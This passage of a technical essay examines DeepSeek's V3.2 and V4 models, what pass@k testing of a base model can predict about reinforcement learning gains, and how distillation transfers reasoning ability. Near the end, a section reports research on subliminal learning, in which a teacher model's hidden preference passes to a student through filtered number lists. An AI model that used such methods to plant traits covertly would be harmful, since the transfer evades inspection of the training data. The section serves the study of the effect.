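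By this time DeepSeek had changed GRPO so that the advantage was the reward minus the group's average. In the earlier example, a correct attempt would get +0.75 and a wrong one −0.25, and a lone success among 16 would get +0.94. Rare successes no longer had such an outsized effect on training. Another change dealt with an obscure fault in mixture-of-experts models. The software that generates attempts and the software that trains on them can send the same token to different experts, so training adjusts the wrong weights. DeepSeek found that forcing both to use the same experts was crucial to keeping RL stable, a fix that no one could have learned from the weights alone.

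DeepSeek also prepared about 85,000 tasks for agents, using models to create many of them. For software repair, it searched millions of problem reports and fixes on the code-sharing site GitHub and built tens of thousands of environments in which a program could test a proposed repair. For general tasks, such as planning a trip under a budget, a model wrote the task, the tools and the checking program, then made the task gradually harder. DeepSeek kept only the 4,417 general tasks that V3.2 solved at least once in 100 attempts, which fits GRPO's need for an occasional success.

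An experimental variant, V3.2-Speciale, did better than the standard V3.2 in mathematics and programming. DeepSeek trained it only on reasoning, penalised long answers less, and added data and a reward method for proofs, which it had left out of R1's training. The variant reached the gold-medal standard at the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad, with 35 points out of 42, and at the International Olympiad in Informatics, where its score ranked tenth. It also solved 10 of 12 problems from the world finals of the main university programming contest, which ranked second. Part of its advantage came from longer answers, which averaged 77,000 tokens on programming-contest problems, against 42,000 for the standard V3.2.

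### V4: starting again

DeepSeek did not build its next generation on these weights. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes two models, V4-Pro, which has 1.6 trillion weights and uses 49 billion of them per token, and V4-Flash, which has 284 billion and uses 13 billion. DeepSeek pretrained them on 33 trillion and 32 trillion tokens respectively. It followed the training schedule of a new model: it raised the learning rate from a low start, began with texts only 4,000 tokens long, and added sparse attention later. By the six-operations rule, training V4-Pro took about 9.7 × 10^24 FLOP, three times as much as V3.

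The stated motive is efficiency on texts of up to a million tokens. V4's attention compresses what it stores about earlier tokens by merging the data for either 4 or 128 tokens into one entry. At a million tokens, V4-Pro needs 27 per cent of V3.2's arithmetic for each new token and 10 per cent of its memory for stored entries, even though V4-Pro uses more weights. DeepSeek had already fitted a new form of attention to old weights in V3.2, but much of V4's design had no counterpart in the old checkpoint. V4-Pro has 384 experts in each layer where V3 had 256, and both V4 models have different connections between layers.

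DeepSeek also had less reason to keep the old weights, because training from scratch now gave better results for the compute used. Training V4-Flash took about 2.5 × 10^24 FLOP, a quarter less than V3. Its base model still beat V3.2's on most of DeepSeek's tests, although the older line had by then received another 1.8 trillion tokens of continued pretraining. *DeepSeek-V4* credits the architecture, better data and improved training. The old base scored higher on a few tests, including one of the programming tests.

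The table below compares the main releases. All scores are percentages. MMLU-Pro is a broad multiple-choice test of knowledge, and Humanity's Last Exam is a set of very hard questions written by experts.

| Model | MMLU-Pro | GPQA Diamond | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 | Humanity's Last Exam | SWE-bench Verified |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| V3 (Dec 2024) | 75.9 | 59.1 | 39.2 | – | – | 42.0 |
| R1 (Jan 2025) | 84.0 | 71.5 | 79.8 | – | – | 49.2 |
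| R1 update (May 2025) | 85.0 | 81.0 | 91.4 | 87.5 | 17.7 | 44.6 |
| V3.1 (Aug 2025) | 84.8 | 80.1 | 93.1 | 88.4 | 15.9 | 66.0 |
| V3.2 (Dec 2025) | 85.0 | 82.4 | – | 93.1 | 25.1 | 73.1 |
| V4-Pro (2026) | 87.5 | 90.1 | – | – | 37.7 | 80.6 |

The software column is the least consistent. DeepSeek tested V3 and R1 with a fixed procedure and the later models as agents, which may explain the apparent fall in May, and V3.1's software score comes from its non-reasoning mode. Still, the rise from 44.6 to 73.1 per cent within 2025 is too large for the testing method alone to explain. The rise was also foreseeable. Guo and colleagues had written that they had hardly used RL on software engineering, because checking each attempt took so long, and that later versions would address this. A rival could have learned more about the coming gains from that remark than from testing R1 on software.

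Knowledge improved much less. MMLU-Pro scores stayed within about a point from R1 to V3.2, though models near the top of a test have little room to improve. Scores on a test of short factual questions had more room to rise, but they also rose little, from 24.9 per cent for V3 to 30.1 for R1. On a later, verified version of that test, V3.2's base model scored 28.3 per cent, V4-Flash's 30.1 and V4-Pro's 55.2. Since V4-Flash was trained on almost as much text as V4-Pro, most of that jump probably came from V4-Pro's greater size. These results support the view of Gudibande and colleagues that pretraining supplies most of what a model knows, and they suggest that a state holding V3-Base could have predicted its successors' factual knowledge fairly well. The olympiad results would have been much harder to predict, because they depended on graders and tasks that DeepSeek had yet to build.

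An agreement covering V3-Base and every model that inherited its weights would have applied to R1, V3.1 and V3.2, including the olympiad variant. It would not have applied to V4, even though V4 came from the same company and drew on V3's pretraining data and V3.2's post-training methods.

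## Can tests on a base model predict what reinforcement learning will add?

According to one argument, a state that held only DeepSeek-V3-Base in December 2024 could have tested how far reinforcement learning (RL) would improve the model. RL strengthens answers that the model itself produces. If it does nothing else, a trained model can only solve problems that its base model could already solve occasionally. Giving the base model enough attempts at each problem would then show the limit of any model made from it by RL alone.

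A language model gives every possible next token at least a tiny probability, so in principle any base model could write any correct solution. The claim that a base model "could already solve" a problem is therefore useful only if it means that a solution turns up within a practical number of attempts.

### How pass@k works

The usual measure is pass@k, the share of problems for which at least one of k attempts is correct. With k = 1 it is the ordinary average score. Making exactly k attempts gives a noisy result, so researchers make a larger number, n, count the correct ones, c, and calculate for each problem

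pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k attempts out of n. The fraction is the share of those choices that contain no correct attempt. Suppose a model solves a problem in 3 of 100 attempts, and k is 10:

C(97, 10) / C(100, 10) = (90 × 89 × 88) / (100 × 99 × 98) ≈ 0.727

This gives a pass@10 of 27.3 per cent. The estimator is unbiased, meaning that its average over many repetitions is the true value. The shortcut 1 − 0.97^10 gives 26.3 per cent, and on average it underestimates pass@10.

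A model can score higher than another at k = 1 and lower at k = 100. For example, on a test of two problems, a base model might solve each in 5 per cent of attempts, while the RL-trained model solves one in 90 per cent of attempts and never solves the other. With one attempt per problem, the trained model scores 45 per cent on average and the base model 5 per cent. With 100 attempts, the trained model scores 50 per cent and the base model more than 99 per cent.

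### Evidence for a limit

Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, found this kind of reversal in real models. They compared Qwen2.5 base models of 7, 14 and 32 billion weights and an 8-billion-weight Llama with versions that other groups had trained by RL, using mathematics tests that ranged from school word problems to the AIME and allowing up to 1,024 attempts per problem. They also compared base and RL-trained models on programming (7 and 14 billion weights) and on problems with pictures (7 billion).

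The RL-trained models solved more problems with one attempt at each, but the base models caught up once the number of attempts reached the tens or hundreds. On Minerva, a set of university-level problems, the 32-billion-weight base model led by about 9 percentage points with 128 attempts per problem. On the 2024 AIME, the 7-billion-weight base model solved 23 of the 30 problems at least once. Its RL-trained version solved 19, all of which the base model also solved.

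The team also trained the 7-billion-weight model themselves and tested it on 821 competition problems that they had kept out of training:

| RL steps | pass@1 (%) | pass@256 (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (base model) | 10.2 | 69.1 |
| 150 | 25.1 | 68.3 |
| 300 | 27.1 | 66.6 |
| 450 | 28.3 | 63.9 |

Training nearly tripled the score on a single attempt but slowly reduced the range of problems the model could solve at all. But this loss is less general than Yue and colleagues suggest. When they compared six RL algorithms, three finished slightly above the base model's pass@256 on these problems, and all six did so on an easier test. Their data show that RL added little to the range of problems the model could solve, but not that it always reduces that range.

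Lucky guesses are a problem for any test with hundreds of attempts. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so 1,024 random guesses would include the right one 64 per cent of the time. Yue and colleagues removed AIME problems that the base model could sometimes answer without reasoning, then read its solutions to the hardest ones left. Five of the six clear cases had at least one valid solution. Their standard was fairly generous, since one of the two base-model solutions they print as correct reaches the right total only because two arithmetic errors of 100 cancel out. The programming results followed the same pattern, and they are harder to explain by luck because code has to pass a whole set of tests.

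The RL-trained models' pass@1 stayed more than 40 points below the base model's pass@256, so even if pass@256 were a firm limit, it would have been a poor predictor of how close a given run would get to it.

The finding is unlikely to carry over to frontier models. The largest model tested had 32 billion weights, and the team's own training run lasted 450 steps, compared with 10,400 for R1-Zero. Yue and colleagues say that longer training and tasks with many rounds of interaction might break the pattern, and developers have since invested heavily in both.

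### Longer runs and wider searches

Researchers at NVIDIA replied in *ProRL* (2025) that RL takes a model beyond its base if training goes on long enough. Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, report that the ProRL run took about 2,000 steps and 16,000 chip-hours on a mix of reasoning tasks. The model had only 1.5 billion weights, and DeepSeek had already trained it on R1's solutions, so it was not a plain base model.

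*The Invisible Leash?* (Wu, Xuan and colleagues, 2025) checked that claim with far more attempts, up to 16,384 per question on some tasks. Four of the researchers had also worked on *ProRL*. Across 3,404 questions, the second version of NVIDIA's model solved 48 that its starting model never solved, but failed on 175 that the starting model had solved. Most of the gains were outside mathematics. On BoxNet, a planning task, an earlier version of NVIDIA's model still led the starting model by 49 per cent to 35 per cent after 16,384 attempts.

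Their results also show that how well a test on the starting model predicts later gains depends heavily on the number of attempts. In one puzzle, the model has to colour a network of 20 points so that no two linked points share a colour. NVIDIA's model solved 88 per cent of these puzzles at the first attempt. The starting model solved none at the first attempt and 4 per cent within 16, but 90 per cent within 4,096. An evaluator who stopped at 16 attempts would have missed nearly all of the gain from reinforcement learning.

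Wu and colleagues found that, out of 2,950 questions, a 14-billion-weight model NVIDIA had trained by RL gained 8 and lost 23. But the model's starting point already solved every 2025 AIME problem within 4,096 attempts, so much of the test could not reveal a new ability. The result therefore does not show that RL matters less in larger models. Testing a frontier model this way would require much harder problems than any in either study.

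*BroRL* (Liu, Lu and colleagues, 2025) reports that NVIDIA's 1.5-billion-weight model stopped improving after about 3,000 steps, and that its mathematics scores fell with further training of the same kind. The scores started rising again after the researchers raised the number of attempts per problem from 16 to 512.

The arithmetic of GRPO makes this plausible. A problem that a model solves once in 1,000 attempts rarely yields a success in a group of 16 attempts, but a group of 512 contains one 40 per cent of the time. The model's apparent limit was therefore partly a limit of the training method. This part of the finding should hold for larger models too, because the probabilities do not depend on the model's size. An experiment on a 1.5-billion-weight model cannot settle whether the extra successes are worth the extra compute in a frontier model.

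### RL on successive checkpoints

The training data of published base models is unknown, which makes it hard to tell what RL has added. Bansal, Mohri and colleagues (2026), in *RL Excursions during Pre-Training*, avoided this problem by pretraining a 1-billion-weight model themselves on 50 billion tokens and running RL from checkpoints along the way. RL raised pass@1 on school word problems from about 2 to about 18 per cent when it started after only 4 billion tokens of pretraining, although some runs from such early checkpoints failed to improve.

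RL from these checkpoints also raised pass@32. When the team fine-tuned the model on worked solutions first, RL slightly lowered pass@32. Bansal and colleagues infer that the narrowing others have seen comes mainly from earlier fine-tuning, because a model already trained on solutions explores less.

That explanation does not fit all the evidence. Yue and colleagues' mathematics models had gone straight from pretraining to RL, and their coverage still shrank. The explanation could account for this only if Qwen's pretraining text contained much the same material as a fine-tuning set. Bansal and colleagues stopped at 32 attempts, where many of Yue's RL-trained models would still have been ahead, so the two sets of results may not conflict.

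Two of their other findings are more useful for forecasting. Checkpoints with a higher pass@k before RL generally had a higher pass@k after it, so the base model's score helped predict the later one. But the gain from RL also depended on the pretraining data. Adding 10 billion tokens rich in mathematics increased the gain on competition problems much more than quadrupling the model's size did. The larger model scored higher before and after RL, but it did not gain more. The team leaves open whether any of this holds at frontier scale, and results from models of 1 and 4 billion weights are weak evidence that it does.

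*Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* describes a similar experiment in chess, where a program can check every move. The models had between 5 million and 1 billion weights. On easy puzzles, RL mostly raised the probability of correct moves that the model already ranked highly. On hard puzzles, it sometimes raised a correct move from below 5 per cent probability into the model's top three, but it also made wrong moves more likely. This explains why pass@1 rose steadily while pass@16 stayed nearly flat in the larger models.

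A patient tester could have found many of those rescued moves, because even a move with a probability of 1 per cent will probably turn up within 100 attempts.

In the most recent study, *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (2026), Cheng, Huang and colleagues used larger models and found both patterns. They trained a 14-billion-weight Qwen3 base model and a 12-billion-weight Gemma 3 on 48,000 mathematics problems. The Qwen model's pass@1024 rose from 34 to 51 per cent on BoxNet, which it had never trained on, but fell on the 2024 AIME, although its pass@1 there improved. They then trained a second copy of Qwen on the same problems plus 5,000 programming problems. On a set of programming-contest problems, one copy's pass@1024 rose above the base model's and the other's fell below it. No one could have predicted the direction of the change from tests on the base model without knowing the training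 set.

Cheng and colleagues also compared the strategies in 16 attempts per question before and after RL. The average number of strategies per question fell from 3.2 to 2.7, but 13 per cent of the trained model's answers used a strategy that did not appear in the base model's 16 attempts. For one programming question, the base model compared every pair of positions in all 16 attempts, while the trained model used a faster binary search in 11 of its 16. Sixteen attempts are too few to show that the base model could never have used the faster method.

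They also prove, for a simplified model, that RL can widen or narrow pass@k just by changing how often a model picks each of the strategies it already has. A rise in pass@1024 therefore doesn't prove that the model has gained a new ability. Both camps' measurements fit this mechanism, which leaves much less to dispute. It also matters little to someone forecasting a rival's model whether an ability is new or was just very rare, because it is available after training either way.

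### Forecasting from the early part of a run

Khatri and colleagues tried to predict the result of RL from the run itself. They fitted this curve to the score R after an amount C of RL compute:

R = R₀ + (A − R₀) / (1 + (C_mid / C)^B)

R₀ is the starting score and A is the ceiling that the score approaches. C_mid is the compute at which the model has made half of the possible gain, and B sets how steeply the curve rises. For their best training method, B was about 2. A run would then make 80 per cent of its possible gain by twice C_mid and 94 per cent by four times C_mid.

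The team fitted the curve to the first 50,000 chip-hours of a run on an 8-billion-weight model, and it closely predicted the scores up to 100,000 chip-hours. R1-Zero's training also took about 100,000 chip-hours, on older chips. The method also worked for a mixture-of-experts model that uses 17 billion weights per token, where a curve fitted to the first 16,000 hours predicted the scores up to 45,000. This is the best evidence so far that such forecasts might carry over to larger models.

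The ceiling depended on the training method as much as on the model, however. Computing the model's last layer at higher precision raised the estimated ceiling from 52 to 61 per cent, with a margin of error of about 2 points. Letting the model write longer answers also raised it. An outsider who ran RL on a copied base model with a slightly worse method could measure a ceiling very precisely and still be wrong about the rival's.

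Khatri and colleagues fitted the curve to scores on 1,000 problems from the same collection as the training problems, which is the easiest case. Cheng and colleagues tried the approach on other tests. They fitted curves to the first 200 steps of their two Qwen runs, then continued the runs to step 350, nearly doubling the compute. The forecasts were reliable in mathematics but less so in programming and planning.

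They also fitted a simpler rule, in which every tenfold increase in compute adds the same number of points. Over the first 200 steps the two rules were often almost impossible to tell apart, so the early data did not show which of the two runs would keep improving. After that, the mathematics-only run stayed closer to the simpler rule, while the mixed run levelled off as Khatri's curve predicts.

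In the chess study, the researchers forecast the results of RL from each model's pretraining loss, which is how badly it predicts text it has not seen, in this case human games. Models with lower loss did better after a given amount of RL, with a rank correlation between 0.93 and 0.99. Models that had seen more games also improved faster per unit of RL compute. The same relations appeared across 14 checkpoints of a 1-billion-weight language model trained mostly on mathematics.

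The researchers needed a family of checkpoints trained on the same data to draw such a line, and they had to run RL on each one. A rival with a single leaked checkpoint has only one point, which isn't enough to draw a line. The developer has all the earlier checkpoints, so it can make this forecast much better.

### What someone with only the base model can predict

Sampling the base model best predicts what RL will add on short problems with answers that a program can check. If the model solves such a problem a few times in 100 attempts, an evaluator should expect RL to make it succeed much more often.

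Repeated failure is weaker evidence. Wu and colleagues calculate that if a model fails 8,192 times in a row, its true success rate could still be as high as 1 in 2,700, at 95 per cent confidence. A model with a true rate of 1 in 10,000 would fail all 8,192 times in 44 per cent of tests. By Li and Liu's formula, RL with the settings from the earlier example (a reward of 1 and β = 0.1) would ideally raise that model's success rate to 69 per cent. A real run would seldom come across a success to reinforce, but training on easier problems of the same kind might raise the rate first.

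Sampling on this scale also takes a lot of compute. Giving a model 8,192 tries at each of 1,000 problems means 8.2 million attempts, while R1-Zero's whole training run took about 5.3 million. At that scale, the evaluator might do better to run RL on the copy and look at the result. The evaluator could stop the run halfway and extrapolate, following Khatri and colleagues.

Neither approach helps much where no automatic grader exists. An evaluator would have struggled to score V3-Base's mathematical proofs, which DeepSeek could not check reliably. Long agent tasks are also hard to test, because each one needs a working environment and thousands of attempts would be slow. All the experiments here used short tasks with checkable answers, so they provide very little evidence about the kind of work on which DeepSeek's later models improved most.

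The rival can also change the starting point by continuing pretraining on new text before applying RL. Results from Bansal and colleagues suggest that a modest amount of well-chosen data could matter more than a larger model. Another option is to train the model on a stronger teacher's outputs. Yue and colleagues compared a 7-billion-weight Qwen mathematics model with a version that DeepSeek had trained on R1's solutions, and the distilled model's pass@k was well above the original's across the values of k tested.

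A state that trains its own copy of a rival's base model therefore gets a lower bound on what the rival's next model can do. The bound is likely to be weakest on tasks where the rival has built graders or training data that nobody else has.

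## Distilling DeepSeek-R1 into smaller models

When DeepSeek released R1 in January 2025, it also released six smaller models made by distilling R1 into existing Qwen and Llama models. Reinforcement learning (RL) mostly builds on answers a model can already produce, whereas distillation trains a student model on another model's solutions, so the student can gain abilities that no test of its base model would have revealed.

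### How a student learns from a teacher

The classic form of distillation uses the teacher's probabilities. At each position in a text, the teacher and the student each give a probability to every possible next token, and training adjusts the student's weights to bring its probabilities closer to the teacher's. The usual measure of the difference is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence:

D_KL(P ‖ Q) = Σ_v P(v) log(P(v) / Q(v))

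P(v) is the teacher's probability for token v, Q(v) is the student's, and the sum runs over the whole vocabulary. The result is zero when the two models agree exactly. Suppose the teacher gives 50 per cent to each of two words, while the student gives 99 per cent to one and 1 per cent to the other. With natural logarithms, the loss is

0.5 × ln(0.5 / 0.99) + 0.5 × ln(0.5 / 0.01) ≈ 1.61.

The student's developer needs the teacher's probabilities for every token in the vocabulary at every position, which in practice requires the teacher's weights or a service that reports those probabilities. Both models must also split text into the same tokens so that their probabilities can be compared directly.

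A simpler form trains the student on the teacher's written answers. This is ordinary supervised fine-tuning, as with Alpaca and Vicuna, and its loss for an answer made up of tokens y_1, y_2 and so on is

−Σ_t log Q(y_t).

This loss, averaged over a very large number of the teacher's answers, equals the KL divergence plus a constant that does not depend on the student, so both forms have the same target. Training on written answers requires only text from the teacher, but that text shows only which token the teacher picked at each position, not the probabilities of the alternatives.

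Training on written answers has a weakness that *Miles v0.1* (2026), a description of post-training software, points out: the student would rarely have written that text itself. Once it makes a mistake that its teacher never makes, it has had no examples of how to recover. On-policy distillation deals with this by having the student write the answer and the teacher grade each token. The grade is

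A_t = log(teacher's probability of token t) − log(student's probability of token t).

If the student gave its chosen token a probability of 20 per cent and the teacher gives it 60 per cent, the grade is ln 3, or about +1.10. If the teacher gives it only 1 per cent, the grade is about −3.00. Training then raises or lowers the probability of each token in proportion to its grade. This is a kind of RL that doesn't require knowing the right answer to the problem. It grades each token separately, while GRPO, the method DeepSeek used for R1, gives one score to a whole attempt.

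The grade, averaged over the student's own writing, is minus the KL divergence with the two models swapped, D_KL(Q ‖ P). In the two-word example, the swapped loss is 0.64 and cannot exceed 0.69 even if the student drops the second word, while the original loss would grow without limit. *Muted Distillation* (2026) describes this training as penalising the student for writing what the teacher would not, but not for dropping some of the teacher's alternatives. A student trained this way may therefore end up with fewer approaches than its teacher.

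The most common version of on-policy distillation needs the teacher's probabilities only for the tokens the student wrote. *DIAL-OPD* (2026) notes that this avoids sending and storing probabilities for the whole vocabulary at each position, which would take a lot of bandwidth and storage. The teacher and student can have different architectures but normally have to share a tokenizer. *Breaking the Tokenizer Barrier* (2026) extends the method to models from different families.

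R1's weights are public, so anyone with enough chips can use it as a teacher in any of these ways. A company that keeps its weights secret can choose to return only text, so outsiders can use its model as a teacher only through supervised fine-tuning on that text.

### DeepSeek's six students

DeepSeek trained each student with supervised fine-tuning alone, making two or three passes over the 804,745 examples it had also used to train R1. About three-quarters of the examples were problems in mathematics or programming. Training the 32-billion-weight student took about 2 × 10^21 FLOP by the six-operations rule, less than a thousandth of the compute used to pretrain DeepSeek-V3.

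DeepSeek calls these models distilled from R1, which is slightly misleading. According to the appendix of *DeepSeek-R1*, the reasoning examples came from Dev2, an intermediate checkpoint, and many of the other examples came from V3's fine-tuning data. The last row of the table is Dev3, which was made from V3-Base with the same examples, so the table shows the effect of one set of examples on seven starting models. All scores are percentages, and LiveCodeBench tests models on programming-contest problems.

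| Starting model | AIME 2024 | GPQA Diamond | LiveCodeBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math 1.5B | 28.9 | 33.8 | 16.9 |
| Qwen2.5-Math 7B | 55.5 | 49.1 | 37.6 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 50.4 | 49.0 | 39.6 |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 69.7 | 59.1 | 53.1 |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 72.6 | 62.1 | 57.2 |
| Llama 3.3 70B (chat model) | 70.0 | 65.2 | 57.5 |
| DeepSeek-V3-Base 671B | 78.1 | 71.2 | 64.6 |

Dev2 scored 74.0 per cent on the AIME, so the 32-billion-weight student came within 1.4 points of its main teacher. V3-Base, trained on the same examples, did better than Dev2. A student can do better than its teacher when the training examples are better than the teacher's average work, as they were here because DeepSeek had kept only correct solutions.

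DeepSeek also tested whether RL could achieve the same results without a teacher. It trained the 32-billion-weight Qwen2.5 base model by RL on mathematics, programming and science problems for more than 10,000 steps, or over 5 million attempts. The resulting model scored 47.0 per cent on the AIME, against 72.6 for the distilled model. The distilled model also led by 17 points on LiveCodeBench and 7 on GPQA Diamond.

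This comparison leaves out the compute used to train the teacher, a much larger model. It also tests RL only when started from a plain base model. QwQ-32B, a later model of the same size from Alibaba's Qwen team, scored 79.5 per cent, so neither result was the limit for a model of that size. DeepSeek expected that adding RL after distillation would substantially improve its students, but left that work to others. NVIDIA later applied RL to the 1.5-billion-weight student in its experiments with long RL runs.

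RL alone did even less for smaller models. In DeepSeek's early experiments, models with 7 billion and 16 billion weights gained almost nothing on the AIME, because they started repeating themselves as their answers grew longer. A later RL run on Qwen2-Math 7B reached 22.3 per cent, compared with 55.5 for the distilled Qwen2.5-Math 7B. The distilled model had a newer base, which probably explains part of the gap. Still, someone who ran RL on a small model and saw little improvement would have been wrong to conclude that the model could not improve much further.

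### A thousand examples

Much less data can also produce a large gain. In *s1*, Muennighoff, Yang and colleagues (2025) collected 59,029 questions and had Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking write out its reasoning and an answer for each. They removed questions that either of two Qwen2.5 models could solve, then chose 1,000 that covered 50 fields and tended to need long solutions. Fine-tuning the 32-billion-weight Qwen2.5 chat model on these took 26 minutes on 16 chips, or about 7 chip-hours.

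The model solved 8 of the 30 AIME problems before this training and 15 after it. At test time, adding the word "Wait" whenever the model was about to stop kept it working and raised its score to 17, compared with the teacher's 18. With only 30 problems and one attempt at each, a difference of one or two means little, but the rise from 8 to 15 is harder to attribute to luck, and the model also improved on two other tests.

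The model trained on all 59,000 examples solved one more problem than the model trained on the selected 1,000, but its training took 394 chip-hours. A model trained on a random 1,000 solved only 11 problems. Another model judged only 53.6 per cent of the selected 1,000 solutions correct, so the student can hardly have been learning mainly facts or finished proofs. Muennighoff and colleagues suggest that Qwen2.5's pretraining data already contained a great deal of reasoning and that fine-tuning merely activated the ability.

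This partly reverses the lesson of a 2023 paper by Gudibande and colleagues, which found that imitating ChatGPT changed a model's style but not its ability. Muennighoff's student model also picked up a style, but a useful one, since working through a problem at length and checking each step helps to solve it, while an organised list in a confident tone does not.

The activation hypothesis probably does not explain all the gains from distillation. The 32-billion-weight student trained on DeepSeek's 800,000 examples scored more than 20 points higher on the AIME than Muennighoff's model did without the "Wait" trick, although DeepSeek's student started from the base model and Muennighoff's from the chat model. Yue and colleagues also found that a distilled model solved problems its base model had missed even after many attempts. A thousand examples may be enough to bring out abilities a model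 nearly has, while hundreds of thousands may also teach it new ones.

### Letting the student write

In the *Qwen3 Technical Report* (2025), Alibaba's Qwen team compared on-policy distillation with RL. The team first trained an 8-billion-weight student on answers from larger Qwen3 models. It then trained one copy of that checkpoint with RL and another with on-policy distillation, using mathematics and programming problems.

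| Training | AIME 2024 | AIME 2024, pass@64 | AIME 2025 | LiveCodeBench | Chip-hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Teacher's written answers only | 55.0 | 90.0 | 42.8 | 42.0 | – |
| Then RL | 67.6 | 90.0 | 55.5 | 52.9 | 17,920 |
| Then on-policy distillation | 74.4 | 93.3 | 65.5 | 60.3 | 1,800 |

Distillation produced a clearly better model with a tenth of the chip-hours, though this figure excludes the compute used to make the teacher model. The reduction is plausible because scoring every token provides far more information than scoring only the whole solution, and a strong teacher can correct a student model that never succeeds on its own.

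The team also concluded that distillation widened the range of problems the student could solve, because pass@64 rose with distillation but not with RL. That fits what Yue and colleagues found, but the rise was one problem out of 30 on each of the 2024 and 2025 AIME exams. The averages are much stronger evidence than the pass@64 scores.

Alibaba trained all six of the smaller Qwen3 models in the same two phases, first on written answers and then with on-policy grading. The *Qwen3-VL Technical Report* (2025) describes the same phases for models that also take images. *DIAL-OPD* notes that by 2026 several open models used the version that grades only the student's chosen tokens. *Muted Distillation* applies on-policy distillation to agents that issue commands over many turns, and hides the student's private reasoning from the teacher to save tokens. On agent tasks, sampling from a base model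 predicts the effects of training poorly.

*Learning beyond Teacher* (2026) tries to make students outperform their teachers. Its method measures how the teacher differs from a reference model and pushes the student further in the same direction. The basic version uses the student's own base model as the reference. The paper also tests a refinement that uses the teacher from before its RL training. A developer would normally have that earlier checkpoint, but an outsider with only the finished model would not. If such methods work at frontier scale, they will weaken the claim in the *International AI Safety Report 2026* that distillation cannot directly advance the state of the art.

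### Where the gains stop

Small students still fall well short of their teachers. The two Qwen3 teacher models scored 81.4 and 85.7 per cent on the 2024 AIME. The student with 14 billion weights scored 79.3, close to the weaker teacher, and the one with 4 billion scored 73.8. The students with 1.7 billion and 0.6 billion weights scored only 48.3 and 10.7, respectively.

The gap also depends on the subject. DeepSeek's 32-billion-weight student was 1.4 points behind Dev2 in mathematics but 8.6 behind on GPQA Diamond, which requires more scientific knowledge. Llama 70B scored higher than the Qwen student on GPQA Diamond but lower on the AIME. A few billion tokens of worked solutions seem to add relatively little to what a model knows.

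The starting model's size only partly predicts the result. After training on the same examples, Qwen2.5 14B matched the AIME score of a Llama model five times its size, and Qwen2.5-Math 7B beat Llama 3.1 8B. The two smallest Qwen models, including the 7B, had received specialised training in mathematics before distillation. Predicting how much a copied model would gain from a teacher therefore requires knowing about its pretraining data as well as its size.

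Distillation can also make a model worse at things the examples leave out. The *Qwen3 Technical Report* compares DeepSeek's 32-billion-weight student with Alibaba's own chat model, made from the same Qwen2.5 base:

| Test | Alibaba's chat model | DeepSeek's distilled model |
|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 18.8 | 72.6 |
| GPQA Diamond | 49.5 | 62.1 |
| Following instructions (IFEval) | 79.5 | 72.5 |
| Instructions over several turns (Multi-IF) | 63.2 | 31.3 |
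| Calling tools (BFCL) | 62.8 | 53.5 |

The collapse on multi-turn conversations is unsurprising, since DeepSeek's examples were almost all single questions and answers. DeepSeek warned that this might limit R1 itself. The narrowness came from the choice of examples, not from distillation. Alibaba distilled Qwen3-14B on a broader mix, and it scored 74.8 per cent on Multi-IF and 70.4 on tool calling despite being less than half the size. Its newer base probably helped too.

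DeepSeek's student model would have seemed worse than its predecessor in tests of conversation alone, while its mathematics results alone would have overstated its general usefulness.

### Traits that pass through unrelated data

A student can also pick up traits that no reader would notice in its training examples. Cloud and colleagues reported this in 2025 and called it subliminal learning. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, repeated the experiment with small open-weight models. They told a teacher model that it loved a certain animal, then asked it to continue lists of three-digit numbers. After filtering out everything except numbers, they fine-tuned a student on 10,000 of these lists and asked it for its favourite animal. In one setting, the share of answers naming the wolf rose from 8.9 to 50.4 per cent. *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal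 Learning* (2026) describes a student that brings up owls even in answers to everyday questions.

Cloud and colleagues saw this transfer mainly when the teacher and student came from the same base model. *Subliminal Learning in Vision-Language Models* (2026) gives a geometric reason. Call the shared starting weights θ, and suppose that giving the teacher its preference moved its weights a distance ε in the direction Δ, where Δ has length 1. Training on the teacher's numbers then changes the student's weights by a small amount δ. The squared distance between student and teacher changes by

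‖δ‖² − 2ε(δ · Δ).

If δ points even partly in the direction Δ and is small enough, this is negative, so the student moves closer to the teacher. Part of that movement strengthens the same preference, although the numbers have nothing to do with animals. The argument requires the student and teacher to start from the same base model. In a model with a different base, the same weights have different functions, so there is no reason to expect a step in the direction Δ to produce a preference for wolves.

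The effect is fragile. Nief and colleagues found it only with LoRA, a method that needs less computation because it freezes the original weights and trains a small addition to them. Making the addition too small or too large weakened the effect, and training all the weights removed it. The wolf score also fell from 50.4 to 12.9 per cent in tests without the opening instruction used in training. But Cloud and colleagues had found the effect reliably in GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 through OpenAI's fine-tuning service. OpenAI does not disclose how that service trains models, so the explanation may not cover every case.

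*Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (2026) reports subliminal learning in a model with only 160 million weights. Artificial number lists that matched how often the teacher used certain numbers preserved 40 to 92 per cent of the effect. Much of the signal was therefore a slight statistical bias, which a filter for suspicious words would not catch.

DeepSeek's Qwen and Llama students did not share R1's base, so they are unlikely to have picked up hidden traits from R1 in this way. R1 is a closer match, because DeepSeek made it by training V3-Base on the outputs of Dev2, which was also built from V3-Base. The same would apply if a state stole a rival's checkpoint and fine-tuned it on the outputs of models the rival later built from that checkpoint. But these experiments concern preferences, and they provide no evidence that a student can learn advanced mathematics from lists of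 random numbers.

### Teachers that come later

Alibaba released Qwen2.5-32B in September 2024, four months before R1. Someone testing it that autumn could have sampled it thousands of times and, with enough chips, run RL on it much as DeepSeek later did, reaching perhaps 47 per cent on the AIME. They could not have trained it on R1's solutions, which did not exist yet. R1 was a better teacher, and its arrival changed what others could make from the same pretrained weights.

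*Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning LLMs* (2026) recounts a smaller example. Muennighoff and colleagues replaced the Gemini solutions with ones from DeepSeek-R1 to make a new version, s1.1, which they describe as better than the original.

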